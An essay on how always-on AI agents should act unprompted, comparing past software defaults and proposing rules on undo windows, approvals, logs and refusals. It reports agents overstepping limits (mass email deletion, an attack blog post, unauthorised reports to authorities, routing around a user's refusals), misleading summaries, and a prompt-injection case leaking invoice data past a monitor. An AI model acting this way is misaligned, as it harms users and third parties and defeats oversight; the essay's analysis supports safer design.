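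If Yue is right, the agent acted as it did because it no longer had her instruction, not because it misjudged what she wanted. An approval rule that exists only in a conversation can disappear this way, but software that blocks deletion until someone clicks "yes" works even if the model loses the instruction. Her experience also weakens the case for a stop command as a safeguard. The command has to reach the agent and take effect in time, and a program can delete hundreds of emails while someone crosses a room to stop it.

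### Acting when nobody asked

Fewer documented cases involve an agent starting something on its own. In one, from February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. The agent's anonymous operator later denied telling it to write the post. Outsiders can't confirm this, but if it is true, the agent chose both the action and its target. Its general instructions may still have encouraged it to be combative.

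A more serious allegation, from September 2026, is that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from a user's Gmail account. An email in the user's "sent" folder would not be enough to establish this, because it would show only that something with access to the account sent it. The user might have approved the message without reading it, or another program might have sent it. Swartz found that people blamed Clippy for changes that other parts of Word had made, and it is even harder to tell which agent acted when several are connected.

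The behaviour is plausible. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in tests where its instructions urged it to act boldly, sometimes contacted the press or the police about a user's apparent wrongdoing. Those tests used another company's model in artificial scenarios, so they don't show whether the Gmail claim is true. In its constitution, Anthropic now asks Claude to rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, because it thinks Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet and mistakes could do great harm. Horvitz's rule supports this, since a false report to the police can harm an innocent person for years and the agent can nearly always message the user first.

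Agents need different limits for overreach during a task and for action that nobody requested. The user can set a budget for a requested task or list the steps that need approval. Limits on unrequested work have to apply before there is any task, such as a rule that a dot may only read. Broad goals make it harder to tell the two apart. If someone tells a dot to find leads for their business, almost any email to a stranger could count as part of the job.

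### What older software could not do

Excel damaged gene lists in a few predictable ways, so researchers could list the gene names at risk. Nobody can list everything at risk from an agent with a browser and thousands of apps. A tester who confirms that the agent asks before sending an invoice still doesn't know what it will do with a wedding invitation.

Steps that are harmless separately can also do damage together. Suppose a dot finds a cheaper internet provider, and its user approves the new contract one day and the cancellation of the old one the next. Both approvals look sensible, but if the new line takes two weeks to install, the household has no internet in the meantime. The user would not see this problem from an approval prompt for each step unless the prompt described the plan.

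Other people now bear more of the consequences. A wrong autocorrection can confuse the recipient of a message the user chose to send, but a dot can contact people its user had no plans to contact. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. If it moves six volunteers by mistake, the user can restore the timetable with a click, but each volunteer may already have arranged childcare or refused other work. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the timetable is restorable, but the volunteers' plans are hard to recover.

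People who don't use these agents will encounter them more often. OpenAI is working on dots that join meetings to take notes, answer questions privately and start follow-ups, according to Ortiz. It also plans to give each dot its own email address, so that users can forward messages to it. If dots also sent their messages from that address, recipients could at least see that an agent had written to them. Reynar, whose company sells a workplace assistant, warns that one person's agent may learn something that colleagues also need to know. For example, a supplier might email one user a new renewal date. If the date doesn't reach everyone who acts on it, the user may be satisfied with the agent even though the rest of the team misses the deadline.

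The last difference is how users find out what happened. Excel never described its conversions, but anyone who looked in the cells could see them. An agent works across many apps, so users will often read its summary instead of checking each app. Whether they notice a mistake then depends on whether the summary mentions it. In the earlier example of a wrongly archived message, the threshold for acting without being able to ask was 0.63 if users noticed 95 percent of mistakes. If the summary mentions only 90 percent of the agent's mistakes and users notice 95 percent of those, they catch about 86 percent, and the threshold rises to 0.82.

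Even that is probably optimistic, because it assumes the agent leaves things out at random. An agent that archives a message because it wrongly treats the matter as settled has no reason to highlight that message in its summary. In OpenAI's cryptocurrency case, the missing item was the one somebody needed to see. An agent's summary is still a useful guide to its reasons, but the list of what it sent, changed, deleted and paid for should come from the apps and the bank, which record each action whether or not the agent mentions it.

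## Which defaults hold up across the cases

The table below compares the cases, including which kind of error, commission or omission, usually does more harm.

| Case | Can the user undo it? | Does the user see it? | Costlier error | Who bears the cost | Who gains from the default | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office Assistant | Yes, except the interruption | Always | Commission | The user | People new to Office | Microsoft switched it off by default, then removed it |
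| Autocorrect | Yes, until the message goes out | Often not | Commission for names, omission for typos | The writer | Most typists | Apple added underlines and kept it on |
| Excel's date conversion | Only until they save the file | Hardly ever | Commission | Researchers who reuse the file | People who enter dates | Scientists renamed 27 genes; the default remains |
| Suggested email text | The text, but not its influence | The text, but rarely a slant | Commission | Writer and recipient | Busy senders, Google | Google extended it to whole drafts |
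| Automatic renewal | Mostly, by refund | Often not | Commission for newspapers, omission for insurance | Inattentive customers | The seller | Lawsuits, refunds and new rules |
| News summaries | No, once someone believes them | The summary, but rarely the mistake | Commission | Publishers and people in the news | Hurried readers, Apple | Apple withdrew them, then added warnings |
| Windows Recall | No, once someone steals a copy | Rarely | Commission | The owner and their contacts | Forgetful owners, Microsoft | Microsoft made it opt-in |
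| Emergency calls | No | Usually, but not on ski slopes | Omission | Dispatchers and other callers | Injured people | Apple lengthened the countdown |
| Always-on agents | Depends on the act | Depends on the record | Depends on the act | The user and their contacts | Busy users, AI companies | OpenAI is making dots more widely available |

Whether a feature lasted seems to depend more on whether the people it helps also bear its mistakes than on how easily users can undo its actions. Microsoft removed the Office Assistant's offers even though they changed nothing in the document, while Apple and Google kept features that place emergency calls, which nobody can take back. Typists who put up with autocorrect's mistakes also get its benefits, and its makers have steadily improved it. Where the harm fell on someone else, outsiders such as the BBC, an Australian regulator and a gene-naming committee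 usually had to step in. These cases are well known partly because something went wrong, so the pattern is only suggestive.

They do provide a good test of six simple defaults for an agent that acts unprompted. All six need some amendment.

### Act without asking only where undoing is cheap and the user sees the act

Autocorrect supports this default best, since a wrong word appears where the user is typing and one key often restores the original. The Excel case shows why the change must also be visible. Users could have kept the original gene names by closing the file without saving, but hardly anyone knew Excel had changed them.

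Emergency calls are the hardest case, because a phone should make them even though nobody can undo a false one. The default therefore needs an exception for when failing to act would do far more harm than an unwanted action and the user may be unable to answer. The exception should be narrow, because a developer could also describe an expiring discount as urgent.

Most of what agents do is probably easy to undo. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were software work, where people usually keep old versions, so the irreversible share may be higher for an agent that handles someone's email and money.

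Anthropic had to judge each action separately, however, and small reversible acts can add up to a change that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent declines a friend's dinner invitation because the user looks busy. The user can reverse this by writing back the same day. But if the agent declines every two weeks for a year, the friend may stop asking. Even if every change remains reversible, undoing them all can take a long time. An agent that makes 20 small changes each working day makes about 5,000 a year, and undoing them at half a minute each would take about 42 hours.

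Individually harmless steps can also add up to harm within a single task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The copying is easy to reverse and the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, but together the two steps would send the auditor raw data, which the user ruled out.

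An agent therefore needs limits on its unprompted actions in total as well as on each one. For example, it could stop making unrequested changes once ten are waiting for the user's review. For sequences like the invoice one, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data each file came from. It caught 89.2 percent of 120 forbidden actions, though some of the 120 were recognisable without any history.

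### Prepare the work and leave the last irreversible step to the user

The study participants who welcomed overnight help and the dot that drafted a forgotten invoice are evidence for leaving the last step to the user. Suggested text fits this default least well, because a slanted draft can shift a writer's opinion even if the writer takes the last step.

The main objection is that people approve the last step without reading it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives a later figure of 97 percent. Most of the commands were probably safe and right to approve, so these figures don't prove that users were careless.

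The results of a controlled test are more worrying. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and, once in each session, replaced a prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

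Anthropic published this study to justify replacing the prompts with that automated check, and the testers were not protecting their own files. But independent research also finds that people pay less attention over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a third of 107 software practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files.

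People ignored prompts long before there were AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and a 2010 study in which people accepted consent requests out of habit because the requests looked like familiar boilerplate. More encouragingly, research from 2013 found that the effect of security warnings depends strongly on their design.

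Asking less often would help. If an agent takes 250 actions a day and asks only about the 0.8 percent that are irreversible, its user gets two questions a day. But the questions also have to be better, because even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt. They asked 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind, to judge six legitimate and six forbidden requests.

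| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 20 points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer. At 33 seconds each, answering 250 prompts a day would take more than two hours, while answering two would take about a minute.

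People may also think harder about a whole plan than about a single step. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some of the difference may reflect taste, since there are many ways to write a program. Still, it makes sense for an agent to ask once about the plan and again before any irreversible step.

Many users have no such choice. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users can barely control. Some people compensate by watching the agent work, but they can't do that when it runs while they're asleep. According to Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically in over 40 percent of sessions, twice the rate of newer users, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

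### Put an undo window before acts that nobody can undo afterwards

The countdown before an emergency call is the best argument for giving users time to cancel before an agent acts. The strongest counterexample is the skiers who never heard the alarm, because a countdown that nobody notices only delays the mistaken call.

For most acts, a question is better than a window. Take the earlier example of an email that saves 2 minutes if the user wants it and wastes 60 if they don't. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time and a question takes up a quarter of a minute, asking first is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.25, or 1.55 minutes. If the agent instead sends the email after a window that the user notices with probability *n*, and noticing it takes no time, the value is

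0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × (1 − *n*) × 60 = 1.8 − 6(1 − *n*)

Acting with an undo window is worse than doing nothing if the user notices less than 70 percent of the windows. It is better than asking only if they notice at least about 96 percent, and a user that attentive could answer a question instead. An undo window is therefore most useful when the user may be unable to answer, or as a second chance after they approve an action, such as a few seconds' delay before an email is sent.

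What happens when the user's time to respond runs out matters more than how long they had. Lumière's help window closed without doing anything, while a crash countdown ends in a call. An agent should act without a response only if doing nothing would be more harmful than acting wrongly. A proposed email to a client should lapse if nobody answers. If an agent schedules something overnight, the countdown should start when the user next looks at the app, because ten minutes at three in the morning gives them no real chance to object.

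### Report every unrequested act in a record the agent cannot shape

Excel is the best case for keeping a record by default. A list of the cells it had converted would have revealed the damaged gene names before publication to anyone who looked. For AI agents, the record also has to come from software other than the agent, as OpenAI's cryptocurrency case showed. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, and 62.6 percent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. In the part of the survey about permissions, 57.9 percent wanted a permanent log.

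Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that shows how this could work. It records each action and its effects directly and never uses the agent's description of them. If evidence is missing, it reports the gap instead of treating the action as safe.

Recall is the hardest case for this default, because a complete record of what an agent read and wrote would be another searchable history of someone's private life. The log should list the act, the time, the account and how to undo the change, without copying the message or document. Leaving out the content makes the log somewhat less useful, but a thief would also learn less from it.

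Most people won't read an agent's log every day, so the log should first list actions the user didn't request, starting with any that are hard to undo. Even if nobody reads it at the time, people can use it later to settle disputes about what the agent did. If ChatGPT's connection to Gmail had such a log, for example, it could show whether ChatGPT sent the alleged email to the FBI.

### Never treat silence as consent to spend money or contact others

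The newspaper trial gives this default its strongest support, because many of the readers who stayed subscribed by doing nothing hardly used the site.

Home insurance and emergency calls show that "never" is too strong, because doing nothing can be far more harmful than acting. The insurance customer has also agreed to the same payment before. An agent that buys something new for its user normally has no such justification. A better default would treat silence as consent only for an act the user has already agreed to, or in an emergency.

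Users could agree to more acts in advance, but they may be reluctant to. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software jobs supervised a simulated agent that proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Before supervising it, one group of 35 set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10.

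When the agent asked, the group that had set rules approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 percent in a group that had set no rules and decided on every action individually. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already taken precautions. The result doesn't prove that rules make people careless, because Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and some people may have wanted the extra actions. But it does suggest that an agent still needs to ask a good question at the time, even when people have written rules beforehand.

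### Whether preferring inaction is a bias

These defaults mostly favour doing nothing when the agent is unsure, and psychologists have long suspected that people excuse inaction too easily. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) tested this in six experiments in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. He either recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne or says nothing when his opponent orders that dressing. In both versions he hopes the opponent will fall ill, but 37 of 57 students rated saying nothing as less immoral.

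Some of the students may have thought that John intended more harm when he spoke. The researchers therefore changed the story so that he was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it. Of 36 people, 33 agreed that his intention was the same in both versions, yet 10 of those 33 thought recommending the dressing was worse.

In another experiment, on medical decisions, an infection had a 20 percent chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that prevented this damage had a 15 percent chance of causing brain damage itself. Participants rated doing nothing as better in 13 percent of comparisons, although it was riskier. When the researchers swapped the two risks, participants rated the treatment, now the riskier option, as better in only 2 percent.

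This preference is called omission bias. *Omission bias* later replicated one of the original studies with 313 people. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was weaker for decisions than for blame, and there was some sign that journals had favoured positive results. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron found that people preferred inaction even when it led to change, so the bias is not just a preference for the status quo.

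A similar bias could easily affect software design. Users will complain if an agent buys the wrong ticket, but may never blame it for failing to mention a scheduling conflict. A developer who responds only to complaints will therefore set the action threshold too high.

The best reply is that an agent acting uninvited often lacks the authority that people in these stories have. Spranca and colleagues deliberately chose cases where respect for someone's autonomy gave no reason to prefer inaction. In one version of the medical problem, the patient had left the decision to the doctor. A stranger who noticed a flight clash on someone's phone would be right to mention it, but wrong to change the ticket with that person's card, even if the change turned out to be welcome. Anthropic says Claude Code's automated check similarly treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the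 user says otherwise.

This reply justifies leaving the ticket alone, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about the clash. It also explains why emergency calls are different, since most people think anyone may call an ambulance for an unconscious stranger. The reply no longer applies once the user has given the agent permission. It is omission bias if a user tells an agent to rebook any flight they are about to miss and the agent does nothing because buying a ticket feels riskier to its developer than doing nothing.

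### Treat a refusal as lasting

A refusal should last, but only for the situation it was about. The Office Assistant's repeated offers to help with letters are the obvious reason to make refusals last. The strongest objection comes from the skiers who turned off Crash Detection, because they also needed it on the drive home. Turning it off only while they were on the mountain would have suited them better.

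Help can still be easy to find after a lasting refusal. In one mode, Horvitz's LookOut acted only when the user clicked its icon. A red check mark on the icon showed when LookOut would otherwise have stepped in, and the user could point at it to see the proposed action.

With AI agents it is also harder to tell what a refusal covers. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex stopped asking but continued the work by another route, and the programmer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users either refuse one action and leave other routes open ("don't read my password file") or rule out a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

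A user's refusal also has to stay in effect throughout a long conversation. In one such conversation, an agent lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait before deleting her emails. The assistant that Zhang and colleagues built to ask better questions keeps the user's replies word for word in a record that the model can add to but not rewrite. The same method would suit refusals.

Approvals should not last in the same way. People often approve requests from habit or under time pressure, whereas refusing takes some thought, so one refusal is probably better evidence of what someone wants than one approval. Software can also mistake a past approval for consent to a new action. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and the check allowed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly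 treated something in the session, such as approval of a similar action, as consent.

### An agent that notices a flight clash

Suppose a user has a flight home at 5 pm on Thursday. Late on Tuesday night, a client moves a meeting to 3.30 pm on Thursday, an hour from the airport. The user is asleep, but their agent notices the clash and finds a later flight with a few seats left. Changing the ticket costs €60.

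The table applies the amended defaults. Those that a row doesn't mention place no further limit on that step.

| Step | What the agent may do | Default that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar and booking, and compare flights | Go ahead, because nothing changes | Cheap to undo and seen |
| Add a note about the clash to the user's private calendar | Go ahead, and mark the note as its own | Cheap to undo and seen |
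| Reserve a seat, if the airline offers a free hold that expires by itself | Go ahead, because silence ends the hold | Undo window |
| Write to the client and fill in the ticket change | Prepare both, but send and pay for nothing | Last step to the user |
| Send the message or pay the €60 | Wait for a yes, however long that takes | Silence is not consent |
| Report in the morning | Show a list made by the calendar, email and airline software | Record the agent cannot shape |
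| Hear "no, I'll sort it out" | Stop, and don't try the client's assistant or a train instead | Lasting refusal |

The approval prompt should explain the consequence as well as the payment. It could say that the user will miss the 5 pm flight if the meeting goes ahead, that the later flight gets them home at 11 pm, and that they could instead ask the client to start earlier. After a refusal, the agent should mention the clash again only if something important changes, such as the airline cancelling the flight.

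Waiting for a yes can be expensive. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the later flight sells out overnight, leaving an alternative that costs €250, which is €190 more than changing now. Waiting then costs a user who wants the change an average of €57 (0.3 × €190). If the user would rather move the meeting, an unwanted change wastes €120, including the fee for changing back. Buying the ticket now is therefore better on average if the agent is more than 68 percent sure that the user wants the change (120/177). An agent that is 80 percent sure would save its user about €22 on average by buying, but the default requires it to wait.

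That is a real loss, and users who dislike it should be able to give permission in advance with a rule such as "spend up to €100 to stop me missing a flight". Since few people in Yan's experiment chose "allow", the agent could suggest such a rule after the first clash, when the user can see what it would have been worth. Until then, the agent could text the user on Tuesday night if they allow late messages. If they replied quickly, they would save most of the money, and the agent would spend nothing without permission.

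The agent should not infer that permission from other approvals. In Yan's experiment, among people asked to approve each action individually, 88 percent agreed to an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 35 percent agreed to $12 of unrequested travel insurance.
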